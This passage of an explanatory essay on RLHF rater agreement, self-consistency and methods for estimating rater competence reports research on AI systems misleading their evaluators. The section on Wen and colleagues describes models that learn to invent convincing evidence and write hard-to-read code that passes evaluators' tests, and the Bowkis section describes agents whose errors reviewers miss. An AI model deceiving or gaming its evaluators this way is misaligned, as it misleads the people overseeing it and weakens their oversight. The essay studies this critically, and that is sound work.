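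But a rater who always prefers the longer answer also discriminates and is consistent. A developer can use Weiss and Shanteau's conditions to catch a rater who answers at random, but not to establish that a consistent rater is right. Einhorn's condition suits the proof but not the joke, so she has to know which kind of item she has before using it.

### When training targets approval

RLHF can make shared error worse because it rewards whatever raters approve of. Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers, of which 60 are right. Each rater approves 90% of the right answers and catches 60% of the wrong ones, independently of the others. Two raters then agree on 70% of the answers, and their ratings are correct 78% of the time. Now suppose training teaches the chatbot to make its mistakes harder to see, while it still gets 60 answers right. If raters catch only 10% of the wrong answers, agreement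 rises to 82% and the accuracy of the ratings falls to 58%.

Cohen's kappa would reveal this problem, since it falls from 0.29 to 0, but only because the raters still miss errors independently. If they all accepted the same nine in ten wrong answers and rejected the same tenth of the right ones, kappa would be 1 and the ratings would still be correct only 58% of the time.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), of the UK's AI Security Institute, make a general argument of this kind in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*. They discuss a plan to have AI agents do the research meant to keep later, more powerful AI systems safe, with human reviewers checking the agents' work.

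Their argument is about what they call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which have no clear evaluation criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Spotting a bus in a photograph is fuzzy, because nobody can write down the exact rule, but people do it well. Deciding whether a set of experiments on today's models shows that tomorrow's model will be safe is also fuzzy, and people may all be wrong about it in the same direction. Training on reviewers' approval then removes only the errors that reviewers notice.

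Bowkis and colleagues expect the agents to make some errors that people rarely would, so reviewers may not think to look for them. For example, an agent testing whether a model schemes might put the word "scheming" in the name of the test file, which would reveal the test's purpose to the model. Agents may also come to use arguments that no person can follow.

A second opinion helps less than it seems to, because human reviewers share biases and AI agents share training data and often the same weights. If agents write ten papers that all conclude a new model is safe, and all ten rest on the same false assumption, they can all be wrong. In most fields, later work corrects such mistakes. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether, and physicists gave up the idea after the experiments of 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905.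 Bowkis and colleagues think that safety researchers can't count on this kind of correction, since developers might release a dangerous system before anyone found the mistake.

How far this applies depends on how much of the training signal comes from approval and how much from results that a computer can check. Bowkis and colleagues don't measure how often reviewers share an error, and they say that many of current models' mistakes are still relatively easy to catch. But the basic mechanism seems right. A rater's blind spot does limited damage when it has no influence on the answers being rated, and much more when training favours answers whose errors the rater misses.

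### An experiment with models that mislead

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tried to measure the effect on real people. They had people judge the outputs of two small models of the time, before and after the models were trained with RLHF. One model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. The other wrote programs.

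Both tasks had reference answers. Several readers without a time limit had established the right choice for each passage, and a program counted as correct if it passed all its tests, 34 on average. The 35 people who judged the arguments had three minutes for each. Ten students with programming experience judged the code, with ten minutes for each program and the option to run it. Participants earned more money for correct judgements.

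The researchers trained two versions of the question-answering model, each with a different reward model. One reward model had learned from human judgements of similar arguments, and the other from people's general preferences between chatbots. The researchers rewarded the programming model for passing the two easiest tests, which imitated the students' habit of writing a few simple tests of their own.

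| | Rise in approval | Wrong judgements, before and after | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' correctness barely improved in any of the three settings. The students spent slightly longer on each program after RLHF, so the evaluators hadn't stopped trying. The trained question-answering model invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The programming model wrote tangled code that was hard to read but passed the students' own tests.

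In the first setting, the evaluators ended up wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than tossing a coin. So raters can agree because they are mostly wrong, which is the lower solution of the accuracy formula. In the second setting, the evaluators' accuracy on wrong answers fell from 53% before training to 30% afterwards. If two evaluators had judged each of those answers independently at the rates in the table, their agreement would have risen from about 50% to 58%.

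A later re-examination by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems with the training. The code had cut each passage to about a tenth of its average length. They estimate that this left 86% to 88% of the examples without enough information to answer the question. The reward models never saw the passage. A model in that position can learn to give convincing answers but not correct ones. Some of the programming problems had also lost text.

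Chandna and colleagues reran the setting with the general reward, using a newer model, the full passages and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% over training. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. They did not rerun the other two settings or repeat the study with human evaluators. They report that Wen and colleagues regard the limited information as part of a realistic design, because human raters often can't check a long source either.

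The human results are still good evidence that a model that has learned to persuade can fool people who have three minutes to check its answers, but they are weak evidence that ordinary RLHF produces such a model. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead, and say that this has happened in products trained on user feedback. Because of its flaw, the experiment also fairly represents a situation that matters here, in which the judge supplying the reward can't see what makes an answer right.

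### What six to four can mean

A split vote is no easier to interpret than a unanimous one, because very different situations can produce the same split. Ten raters who each toss a coin will split 6 to 4, in one direction or the other, about 41% of the time. If six raters firmly believe that a joke is too cruel and four firmly believe that it isn't, they will split 6 to 4 every time. The same split could also come from six specialists outvoting four novices, or the reverse.

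Vote counts from more items can help distinguish opposing camps from guessers if the camps keep the same members. Two fixed camps that always oppose each other might split 6 to 4 every time, whereas guessers would also produce 5 to 5, 7 to 3 and the occasional 9 to 1. But people's views on one joke may not predict their views on the next. Suppose every rater has a firm opinion of every joke, and each joke has an even chance of striking each rater as too cruel, independently of the others. Over a thousand jokes, the vote counts would follow the same distribution as if the raters had tossed coins. To reveal the difference, the raters would have to judge the same jokes again. Raters with firm opinions would repeat their answers, while guessers would match their own earlier answers about half the time.

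## Checking whether raters agree with themselves

A rater's self-consistency is the share of repeated items that get the same rating both times. Researchers seldom measure it. For *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) searched an archive of more than 80,000 papers on language processing and found only 56 that reported it.

### Building the test

A plain repeat shows the rater the same item again after a delay. It can reveal guesses, slips and opinions too weak to stay the same. A reworded repeat changes the phrasing of the item or the question but keeps the substance, so a large change in the rating suggests that the rater was responding to the wording. When raters compare two answers, the developer can also swap the order to detect habits such as always choosing the answer on the left. A rater with that habit would choose the same answer on every plain repeat but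 switch to the other answer whenever the order was swapped.

Rewording takes care, because a small change can alter the question. Replacing "accurate" with "accurate and complete", for example, adds a second criterion. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) give this example in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. They also suggest repeating 5 to 8% of each rater's items unchanged, in a later session if possible and otherwise with at least 20 other items in between. For a project with 10,000 ratings at 50 cents each, repeating 5% costs $250.

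They consider 15 to 20 repeats enough to estimate one rater's self-consistency reliably, which seems optimistic. If a rater gives the same answer on 15 of 20 repeats, the 95% interval runs from about 53% to 89%. Narrowing it to 10 percentage points either side of the estimate takes about 70 repeats.

Measured self-agreement also depends on how close two scores must be to count as a match. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters scored pairs of AI responses on a five-point scale, and later saw some pairs again in the opposite order. Every repeat score was within one point of the original. Agreement within one point is a lenient standard, since someone who picked scores at random would meet it about half the time, and someone who used only 3 and 4 would always meet it.

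Memory can also inflate the result, because a rater who recognises an item can repeat the earlier answer without judging it again. If raters remember and repeat half of their answers, and match on only 52% of the rest, their measured self-consistency would be 76%.

A longer delay should reduce this effect. Abercrombie and colleagues cite two studies in which raters agreed with themselves less as the interval grew, from minutes to days in one and from a week to a month in the other. The raters may have forgotten their earlier answers, but they may also have changed their minds. Developers can also disguise a repeated item, for instance by renaming the variables in a proof.

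### Repeating the 6 to 4 vote

Suppose the ten raters who split 6 to 4 over the joke see it again. If each rater had answered at random, saying "too cruel" with probability 0.6, the chance that a rater gives the same answer twice would be

0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52.

If raters hold firm views, the chance that each gives the same answer twice is close to 1. Ten raters with firm views should therefore produce nine or ten matches, compared with about five if they answer at random. Random answers would give nine or more matches only about 1.5% of the time, so repeating even one item is informative. The developer has to compare each rater's own two answers rather than the totals, because random answers would produce the same 6 to 4 total again a quarter of the time.

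When everyone answers at random with the same probability, raters agree with each other exactly as often as they agree with themselves. When views are firm, self-consistency is near 100% while raters still often disagree with each other. The gap between the two rates is therefore more informative than either rate alone. If two raters say "too cruel" with probabilities *p* and *q*, and answer independently each time, then

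chance of disagreeing with each other − average chance of disagreeing with themselves = (p − q)².

The right-hand side measures how far the raters' underlying tendencies differ. But it would be just as large for the proof if six raters consistently missed an error that the other four consistently caught, so a large gap doesn't show whether the raters differ in values or in ability.

Real panels usually fall somewhere in between. Self-consistency of 75% could mean that half the raters have firm views and the other half guess at random, or that every rater picks their preferred answer about 85% of the time. If the same people guess on every item, measuring each rater's self-consistency over many items will distinguish the two cases.

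### Self-consistency in practice

For each of four language tasks, Abercrombie and colleagues chose 50 items on which earlier raters had disagreed. They had 16 crowd workers label the items, then label them again two weeks later.

| Task | Number of labels | Agreement between raters | Self-consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the text offensive? | 2 | 68.3% | 74.4% |
| Is its sentiment positive, negative or neither? | 3 | 63.6% | 69.2% |
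| Does one sentence follow from another? | 3 | 58.6% | 72.6% |
| Does an expression refer to something? | 2 | 76.2% | 80.5% |
| Overall | | 66.7% | 74.2% |

Raters disagreed with each other on 33.3% of the items and changed their own answers on 25.8%, which leaves 7.5 percentage points for stable differences between raters. By this rough calculation, raters' own inconsistency could account for more than three-quarters of the disagreement between them. A few careless people can't explain this, because every rater's self-consistency was between 67.5% and 81.5%. *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability* (Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran, 2023) had reported a similar average self-consistency, 74.5%, for hate speech.

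The researchers expected raters to be more consistent when judging offence and sentiment than on the two more linguistic tasks, because they thought people hold stable personal views about offence and sentiment. The results did not support this. The two tasks with the most consistent answers were also the ones with only two labels, which makes repeated answers more likely to match by chance, so the order of the tasks may mean little.

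People can be inconsistent even about their own preferences. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared pairs of answers to questions they had once asked ChatGPT. One answer in each pair drew on personal information about the participant. Ten participants repeated 75 of these comparisons three days later and preferred the same answer 68.0% of the time. The figure was 73.9% when they had first called one answer much better and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better. The 58.6% comes from only 29 comparisons, so the difference is uncertain. Nobody is better placed than the participants to say which answer they would rather receive, so a lack of competence is unlikely to explain most of these reversals.

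Experts can also be inconsistent. Shvets (2026), in *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, studied one expert who divided three Sumerian myths into segments and gave each segment one of seven roles in the story, such as "disruption" or "return". The expert did this three times for each myth, at intervals of five weeks to ten months. Cohen's kappa between the expert's readings was 0.47 to 0.73 for where segments began, but only 0.17 to 0.29 for their roles. The expert had devised the seven roles, so unfamiliarity with them can't explain the low agreement.

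In two of the myths, the expert often started the same role one step earlier or later than before, which suggests that the borders between roles were blurred more than that the labelling was random. Three AI models repeated their labels more reliably than the expert, with kappas of 0.50 to 0.85, although their runs were almost simultaneous. Shvets proposes that unusually stable labels could reveal that a supposedly human rater had used a model, but a study of one person is too little evidence for such a test.

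Raters may also have habits that show only across many different items. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, trained a classifier to identify which of four raters had written a label and its explanation. It was right 57% of the time when given one annotation and 96% when given the average of 50. The explanations differed in length and phrasing, so the classifier's accuracy could reflect a stable writing style as much as stable values.

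### How inconsistency limits agreement

Inconsistent raters can't agree closely with each other, even if their underlying views are identical. Suppose each score is the sum of a settled view and a random error that changes every time. A rater's reliability is the correlation between first and second scores for the same items. If two raters' errors are independent, then

observed correlation = correlation of settled views × √(reliability of A × reliability of B).

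If two raters have identical views and a reliability of 0.6 each, the observed correlation is 1 × √(0.6 × 0.6) = 0.6. Someone who saw only this figure might wrongly conclude that the raters had different values. If two raters with the same reliability had an observed correlation of 0.3, their settled views would correlate at only 0.5, so their views really would differ.

The same formula can mislead when raters remember their earlier answers. If memory raises the measured reliability from 0.6 to 0.9, an observed correlation of 0.6 seems to imply that the raters' settled views correlate at only 0.67, and the developer would conclude that their views differ when they don't. Averaging several ratings from each person reduces random error. With two independent ratings per item, reliability rises from 0.6 to 0.75, and so does the highest correlation the raters can reach.

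### The Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau index

A rater who gives everything a 5 is perfectly consistent and useless. The ratio in *Empirical assessment of expertise*, called the Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau index, addresses this by comparing how much ratings vary between items with how much they vary on repeats:

CWS = mean square between items / mean square between repeats of the same item.

The mean squares come from analysis of variance. With two ratings per item, the numerator is twice the variance of the items' average ratings, and the denominator is half the average squared difference between an item's two ratings. A rater who guesses will score around 1.

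Suppose three raters score three proofs twice on a scale from 0 to 10.

| | Proof 1 | Proof 2 | Proof 3 | Between items | Between repeats | CWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A | 2, 3 | 5, 6 | 8, 9 | 18 | 0.5 | 36 |
| Rater B | 4, 6 | 6, 4 | 7, 9 | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| Rater C | 8, 9 | 5, 6 | 2, 3 | 18 | 0.5 | 36 |

Rater B distinguishes the proofs less clearly and rates them less consistently, so B's index is much lower. But raters A and C have the same index even though they rank the proofs in opposite orders. A rater who consistently applies a wrong rule, such as rewarding length, can therefore score as high as an expert.

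Weiss and Shanteau demonstrated the index with two studies in which it distinguished experts from non-experts. But in Pauley, O'Hare and Wiggins's *Measuring expertise in weather-related aeronautical risk perception*, qualified pilots, student pilots and geography students rated how risky it would be to fly in various weather conditions, and the three groups' scores on the index did not differ significantly. Flight experience was also unrelated to the score.

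### Answers without a real opinion

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse compared answers that the same people gave to the same survey questions at different times. On several political issues, the correlations between earlier and later answers were low, which suggested that many respondents had no opinion and answered anyway. Social scientists call such answers non-attitudes. A rater who has to score every item may produce them too.

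Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers should check for non-attitudes before deciding how to combine ratings. They distinguish four types of response:

- A non-attitude has no opinion behind it, so developers should exclude it or give it less weight.
- A constructed preference is one the rater forms on the spot from whatever stands out. It carries some information, but a better question might get a steadier answer.
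- A measurement artefact comes from confusion or inattention, which developers can address by improving the task or screening raters.
- A genuine preference belongs in the training data, even if raters' preferences differ.

The researchers looked for inconsistency in two existing data sets. In PRISM, people scored chatbot replies from 1 to 100, and in PluriHarms, 100 raters scored how harmful requests were from 0 to 100. To find similar prompts that the same person had rated, the researchers used software that turns each prompt into a vector and measures the angle between vectors. Vectors that point the same way have a similarity of 1. The cut-off was 0.9 for PRISM and 0.7 for PluriHarms, which had no exact repeats. A pair counted as inconsistent if the person's two scores differed by at least 15 points. This was true of 136 of 683 pairs (19.9%) in PRISM and 240 of 673 (35.7%) in PluriHarms.

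Neither figure measures self-contradiction alone. In 71 of the 136 PRISM pairs, the two replies differed, so the rater may have liked one better. A check in the paper's appendix applied the same cut-off to a much larger set of PRISM pairs and found 54.9% inconsistent, so the result depends heavily on which pairs are included.

The 673 comparisons in PluriHarms came from only seven pairs of prompts, and four of those pairs differed in substance. In one pair, for example, one prompt asked for a more graphic account of cruelty to a cat than the other did. By the appendix's definitions, raters in about 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" comparisons gave a clearly higher harm score to the prompt that the researchers also considered worse, so they were rightly telling the prompts apart.

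The other three pairs make a better rewording test. The two ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of 281 comparisons. This share was 5.0% for two harmless questions about Goldman Sachs executives and 24.2% for two requests for help running a nuclear reactor dangerously. One rater gave 100 to the request that mentioned overriding "boron control systems" and 0 to the one that mentioned manipulating "boron levels". Ghafouri and colleagues see this as a constructed preference. It could equally be a competence failure, since a rater who doesn't know what boron does in a reactor has to go by how alarming the words sound.

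The closest thing to a repeat test was a set of 44 PRISM cases in which a rater had scored the same reply from the same model to the same prompt more than once. The scores differed by 15 to 90 points, 35 on average. The researchers selected these cases because the scores differed, so the sample can't show how often raters repeat their scores. They classified 25 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as measurement artefacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference.

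One rater gave the greeting "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100. The researchers could think of no plausible preference about such a reply, so they called the scores a non-attitude. That is reasonable, but PRISM showed people the opening replies of several models together, and the same greeting might seem better when the replies beside it were worse. The researchers also used the content of each exchange to classify it, so their finding that all 18 inconsistencies on greetings and similar content were non-attitudes follows largely from their own rule.

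### What filtering removes

Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out the more inconsistent raters changes the majority harm label on 18.6% of prompts in PluriHarms. They identified these raters with a different measure, the inconsistency ratio. This is the variance of a rater's scores for prompts on one theme, such as self-harm, divided by the variance expected from random sets of that rater's scores. They treated a low ratio as a sign of consistency.

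But the prompts within a theme are different items. A rater who gives every prompt about self-harm a 90 looks consistent, while one who scores a request for instructions higher than a request for help looks inconsistent. The same variation would improve the second rater's result on the Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau index.

Raters with a ratio above the median also gave harm scores averaging 13.2 points lower, and the correlation between the ratio and the average harm score was −0.65. Removing these raters leaves a stricter panel, so some labels may change because the panel has lost a more permissive viewpoint. But careless raters may only look permissive. If most prompts are clearly harmful, people who answer without reading will score them lower than people who read them. A repeat test could separate these explanations, because raters with a settled permissive view would give the same low scores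 again. Political views and demographic traits hardly predicted the ratio, so the filter probably doesn't remove one political group, but it could still remove people who share a more permissive view of harm.

The published 18.6% figure seems to combine two counts, only the first of which comes from filtering out inconsistent raters. In the simulation described in the appendix, panels of five drawn from the more consistent half of the raters changed the label on 17 of the 150 PluriHarms prompts, or about 11%. Panels from the less consistent half changed it on 11 prompts. A comparison with randomly chosen halves would show how many labels change by chance. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering out inconsistent raters improves a reward model.

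### Interpreting stable and unstable answers

Abercrombie and colleagues proposed using self-consistency to sort disagreements by cause. If raters disagree with each other but each is self-consistent, they probably hold different perspectives. If they also disagree with themselves, the item is probably ambiguous or difficult, or the raters did poor work. To test this, two researchers labelled items as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward. Their labels did not significantly predict where the items fell in the scheme (p = 0.26), and the scheme has no experimental support so far. However, the test was weak, because the study was small and the two researchers had low agreement with each other (kappas of 0.02 to 0.47 across the four tasks).

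If a rater's answer to the joke keeps changing, that is evidence against a settled value, but the rater may understand the joke perfectly and find it a close call. Someone who calls it too cruel three times out of four has a weak preference, and Ghafouri and colleagues accept that weak preferences can be worth training on.

With the proof, a rater who changes their answer limits their own accuracy, just as disagreement between two raters limits theirs. A rater who repeats their earlier answer 74% of the time can be right at most 87% of the time on average. But a rater who reaches that limit may still be the most accurate person available, and some of the errors may be slips.

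Raters who give stable answers can still be wrong, and they may be answering different questions. If one takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, both can repeat all their ratings and still disagree with each other.

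## Estimating competence when there may be more than one right answer

Repeated ratings can show that all ten raters have firm views about the joke, but not whether the six or the four are better judges. Statisticians have tried to estimate each rater's competence from the ratings alone, by comparing raters over many items. The older methods assume that every item has one right answer. Some later ones give each camp of raters its own right answers, where a camp is a group whose answers follow a common pattern across many items.

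### Dawid and Skene's method

*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) deals with patient records in which the answers could be wrong and nobody knew the true ones. The method records each rater's error rates in a table called a confusion matrix. With two labels, the matrix has two unknowns, such as how often the rater passes a sound proof and how often the rater catches a flawed one. With a five-point scale it has 20, so the method then needs many ratings from each person.

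The algorithm starts with a guess at the answers, usually the majority vote, and then alternates between two steps:

1. Estimate each rater's error rates, and the share of items with each answer, as if the current answers were right. If an answer is only 70% certain, it counts as 0.7 of an item.
2. Use those rates to recalculate the probability of each answer to each item:

P(answer is k) ∝ (share of items with answer k) × (probability that rater A gives A's label when the answer is k) × (the same for B) × …

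Suppose three raters judge whether 200 proofs are sound or flawed. To simplify the arithmetic, suppose also that each pattern of votes is as common as its opposite, with "sound" and "flawed" swapped, so that a single accuracy is enough for each rater.

| Votes | Proofs | Chance that the majority is right, round 1 | Round 2 | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three agree | 90 | 99% | 98% | 98% |
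| Only A differs | 26 | 68% | 59% | 38% |
| Only B differs | 42 | 87% | 85% | 90% |
| Only C differs | 42 | 87% | 85% | 90% |

Rater A matches the majority on 174 proofs, or 87%, and B and C each match it on 79%. If A calls a proof sound and B and C call it flawed, "sound" gets a weight of 0.87 × 0.21 × 0.21 = 0.038, and "flawed" gets 0.13 × 0.79 × 0.79 = 0.081. The chance that the proof is sound is therefore 0.038 / (0.038 + 0.081), or 32%.

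In round 2 the estimated accuracies change to 85% for A and 74% for B and C, and the chance that this proof is sound rises to 41%. That chance passes 50% in round 7 and settles at 62%, with final estimated accuracies of 90% for A and 70% for B and C. Dawid and Skene describe the algorithm as "slow but sure". A's answer ends up outweighing the majority's because B and C each often disagree with both other raters, while A seldom does.

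As before, the votes would fit the reversed answers equally well, here with accuracies of 10%, 30% and 30%, but starting from the majority vote leads to the solution in which raters do better than chance. Two raters are too few to estimate separate error rates. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) used the method on two AI models that classified code comments, so it had to start from 400 human labels and assume in advance that the models were usually right.

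The key assumption is again that raters make their errors independently, as *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) notes. Suppose B and C rely on the same cue and always give the same answer, which is right 70% of the time, while A is independently right 90% of the time. A then agrees with them on 66% of the proofs. The method estimates that B and C are always right and that A, the best of the three, is right 66% of the time.

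### Difficulty and guessing

Dawid and Skene's method also ignores the fact that some items are harder than others, as *Inferring ground truth from multi-annotator ordinal data* (2013) points out. GLAD, which Whitehill and colleagues introduced in 2009, adds difficulty. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) gives its formula:

P(rater is right) = 1 / (1 + e^−αβ).

Here α is the rater's ability and β is how easy the item is. A rater with α = 2 is right 88% of the time when β = 1, but only 55% when β = 0.1, so a mistake on a hard item counts less against a rater. In the original version of GLAD, β can't be negative. An able rater therefore does no worse than guess on even the hardest item, and the model can't represent a proof that fools most competent people.

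MACE, from 2013, adds an account of how raters go wrong. Each rater gives the right answer to an item with some probability, which is that rater's competence. Otherwise the rater ignores the item and picks a label out of personal habit, such as always clicking "acceptable". This is a good description of crowd workers who rush through a task for the money. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) bases its own model on MACE.

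### How a consistent minority loses

Suppose the ten raters judge 100 jokes and never contradict themselves. All ten find 30 of the jokes too cruel and 30 acceptable. On the other 40, the same six say "too cruel" and the same four say "acceptable".

Dawid and Skene's method treats the six stricter raters as right about every joke. It therefore counts 70 jokes as too cruel and estimates that the four permissive raters miss 57% of them. GLAD counts the 40 disputed jokes as hard, but in its best fit the six still get them right while the four guess. MACE fits the four's ratings perfectly by treating them as people who judge 43% of the jokes and mark the rest "acceptable" without looking.

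Rating more jokes would only make these estimates more certain. The six count as competent because they outnumber the others. If the developer hired three additional permissive raters, the three methods would give the strict raters the lower competence estimates instead. When there may be no single right answer, "competence" in these models means closeness to the dominant pattern.

### Cultural consensus theory

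Anthropologists face a similar problem when they ask members of a culture about it, because they have no list of right answers to check against. *Culture as Consensus* (Romney, Weller and Batchelder, 1986) proposed a way to estimate both the right answers and how well each person knows them. In its model, rater *i* knows the answer to any question with probability D_i, the rater's competence, and otherwise guesses, with each of the L possible answers equally likely.

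If two raters both know the answer, they match. If at least one is guessing, they match with probability 1/L. So the share of questions on which they match is

M = D_i D_j + (1 − D_i D_j) / L,

which rearranges to

(L × M − 1) / (L − 1) = D_i D_j.

The agreement between two raters, corrected for guessing, equals the product of their competences. Three raters form three pairs, which give three equations for the three unknown competences.

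Suppose three raters answer yes-or-no questions. Raters 1 and 2 match on 74% of them, raters 1 and 3 on 70%, and raters 2 and 3 on 65%. The corrected agreements are 0.48, 0.40 and 0.30. Multiplying the two figures that involve rater 1 and dividing by the third gives the square of rater 1's competence, 0.48 × 0.40 / 0.30 = 0.64, so rater 1's competence is 0.8. The same calculation gives 0.6 for rater 2 and 0.5 for rater 3. Since the raters sometimes guess correctly, they would be right on 90%, 80% and 75% of the questions.

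With more than three raters, there are more equations than unknowns, so a computer finds the competences that fit best. The votes of more competent raters then count for more. If a rater with a competence of 0.8 says "true" and one with 0.2 says "false", and both answers were equally likely beforehand, the chance of "true" is 86%.

Romney and colleagues tested the method on 41 students who answered 40 true-or-false questions of general knowledge. Competences estimated without the answer key correlated at 0.93 with those calculated from it. The estimates were slightly too high on average (0.54 compared with 0.49), as one would expect if the students shared some errors. The method recovered the right answer to 39 of the questions, and to 37 with the answers of only four students. The one it got wrong with the full group was whether the star of the film *Spartacus* was called Burton, to which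 most students wrongly said yes. The calculated probabilities were generally so close to 0 or 1 that they would have been little help in spotting the mistake.

The theory works best when the goal is to measure the consensus itself. In a town in Guatemala, 24 people sorted 27 diseases into contagious and not contagious. Their average competence was 0.82, and the method classified every disease with more than 99.99% confidence. Yet 17 of the 24 said that polio was not contagious. That's good evidence of what people in the town believed, but polio is contagious. A developer who wants to know whether a proof is valid needs the correct answer, which may differ from the raters' consensus.

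### Testing for a single consensus

Cultural consensus theory includes a check, which the three earlier methods lack, on whether everyone shares one set of right answers. If they do, a single list of competences should explain the whole table of corrected agreements, apart from sampling error. Eigenvalues measure how much of the table each independent pattern explains. The largest should be several times the next, and the competences that go with it should all be positive. A common rule is that the ratio should be at least 3. For the general-knowledge test, the two largest eigenvalues were 13.95 and 2.71, a ratio of just over 5.

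Romney and colleagues also had 23 people in the Guatemalan town say which diseases needed "hot" or "cold" remedies. On this question, the two strongest patterns explained 23% and 20% of the variation, compared with 69% and 8% for contagion. Eleven of the competence estimates were negative, which the model does not allow because competence is how often a person knows the answer. Negative estimates appear when a rater tends to disagree with the dominant pattern, so they can indicate a second group with a different view.

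To look for a second camp, the researchers repeated the analysis with only the 12 people whose values were positive. These people did not form a single consensus either, with two patterns that explained 24% and 22%. The researchers concluded that the townspeople had no coherent shared beliefs about hot and cold remedies, and did not claim to have found two camps.

*Carefully Considering Culture* (2026), which later applied the method to language models, removes this warning by defining competence using the absolute value of each rater's score. A rater who always disagrees with the consensus could then appear as competent as one who always agrees with it.

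The check would catch the dispute over the 100 jokes. The two camps agree on 60% of them, which is 0.2 after correction for guessing, and the two largest eigenvalues are 6.4 and 3.6, a ratio of only 1.8. But if the camps disagreed on 20 jokes instead of 40, the ratio would be 4.3 and the data would pass. The four permissive raters would then get an estimated competence of 0.83, and the other six 0.94. With camps of this size, the check misses any disagreement over fewer than about 27% of the jokes.

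The check can also fail when there clearly is one right answer. *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions* (2017) reports ratios of 2.76 and 2.62 for two groups answering questions about US state capitals, and 2.81 for a set of trivia questions. These low ratios are more likely to come from ignorance or misconceptions than from different values.

A very high ratio doesn't establish that a right answer exists. *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (2026) had a language model answer moral dilemmas as four characters from each of 20 countries. The median ratio was 22 or 23, depending on the model. All four characters gave the same answer to about 90% of the dilemmas, as one would expect when one model plays all of them. The documentation for *Romney*, a software package for this kind of analysis, describes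 its rules of thumb as "guidelines, not proof of a single shared culture".

### Models with several consensuses

Later versions of the theory allow more than one set of right answers. *Harnessing Collective Intelligence Under a Lack of Cultural Consensus* (2023) builds on one of these, the Continuous Response Model, which is designed for ratings on a continuous scale. The model can place raters in different groups, each with its own consensus, and evaluates each rater against their own group's consensus.

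The model also estimates how hard each item is and how each rater uses the scale. One parameter moves all of a rater's scores up or down, and another stretches or compresses them. Two people may agree about which jokes are crueller even though one scores every joke 20 points higher. A model without these parameters could treat that habit as a difference of opinion. *Exploring Public Opinion on Responsible AI Through The Lens of Cultural Consensus* (2024) uses the same basic model for a public survey, where the researchers couldn't assume that everyone shared one view.

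For the 100 jokes, a model with two consensuses would give all ten raters full competence, which seems right. But if every rater could have a private consensus, everyone would be perfectly competent and the estimate would be meaningless. The model therefore needs enough items to establish that a camp exists, and a rule against adding camps that improve the fit only slightly.

### NUTMEG

NUTMEG, the model by Ivey and colleagues, keeps MACE's account of guessing but gives each group of raters its own right answers. It assumes that ratings arise in the following way:

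1. Each group has a true label for each item, with every label equally likely in advance.
2. When a rater judges an item, chance decides whether the rater answers properly or "spams". The probability of answering properly is the rater's competence.
3. A rater who answers properly gives the group's true label.
4. A rater who spams picks a label according to personal habit.

The algorithm then infers the most plausible labels and competences from the ratings. If women and men consistently disagree about a comment, each group gets its own label. If one man disagrees with the other men on many unrelated items, his estimated competence falls. "Spam" means any departure from the group's label, including an honest mistake.

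To test NUTMEG, Ivey and colleagues simulated 150 raters, with 80% in one group and 20% in the other, and 500 items with two possible labels. They varied the share of items on which the groups really disagreed from none to all, and the average rate of spam from 0 to 25%. Each item received five ratings. Because the data were artificial, they knew the true labels and each rater's true competence.

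NUTMEG's estimates of competence had an average correlation of 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for MACE. As the groups disagreed more often, the older methods recovered fewer of the minority's labels, while NUTMEG still recovered most of them. These results are encouraging, but the test favoured NUTMEG because the simulated raters behaved as it assumes. The averages also include cases where the groups disagreed on every item, so the advantage over MACE may be smaller when disputes are rare.

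NUTMEG also overestimated disagreement between groups when there was very little and underestimated it when there was a lot. This could be a problem for proofs, where a few careless ratings might make groups that agree appear to differ.

Estimating a small group's labels accurately takes many ratings per item. With a minority of 30%, five ratings per item gave 92% accuracy on the minority's labels. With a minority of 10%, 15 ratings per item weren't enough to match that, partly because about a fifth of the items would still have no rating from the minority. Recruiting more people from the small group is a better use of money than adding ratings from randomly chosen raters.

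Ivey and colleagues tested NUTMEG on real ratings of politeness and offensiveness. They grouped raters by gender, age, race and education, used NUTMEG to clean the ratings, trained text classifiers on the results, and compared the predictions with the votes of other raters. On politeness, these classifiers matched the votes better than ones trained on majority votes, MACE's labels or the raw ratings. On offensiveness, no method did significantly better than the others.

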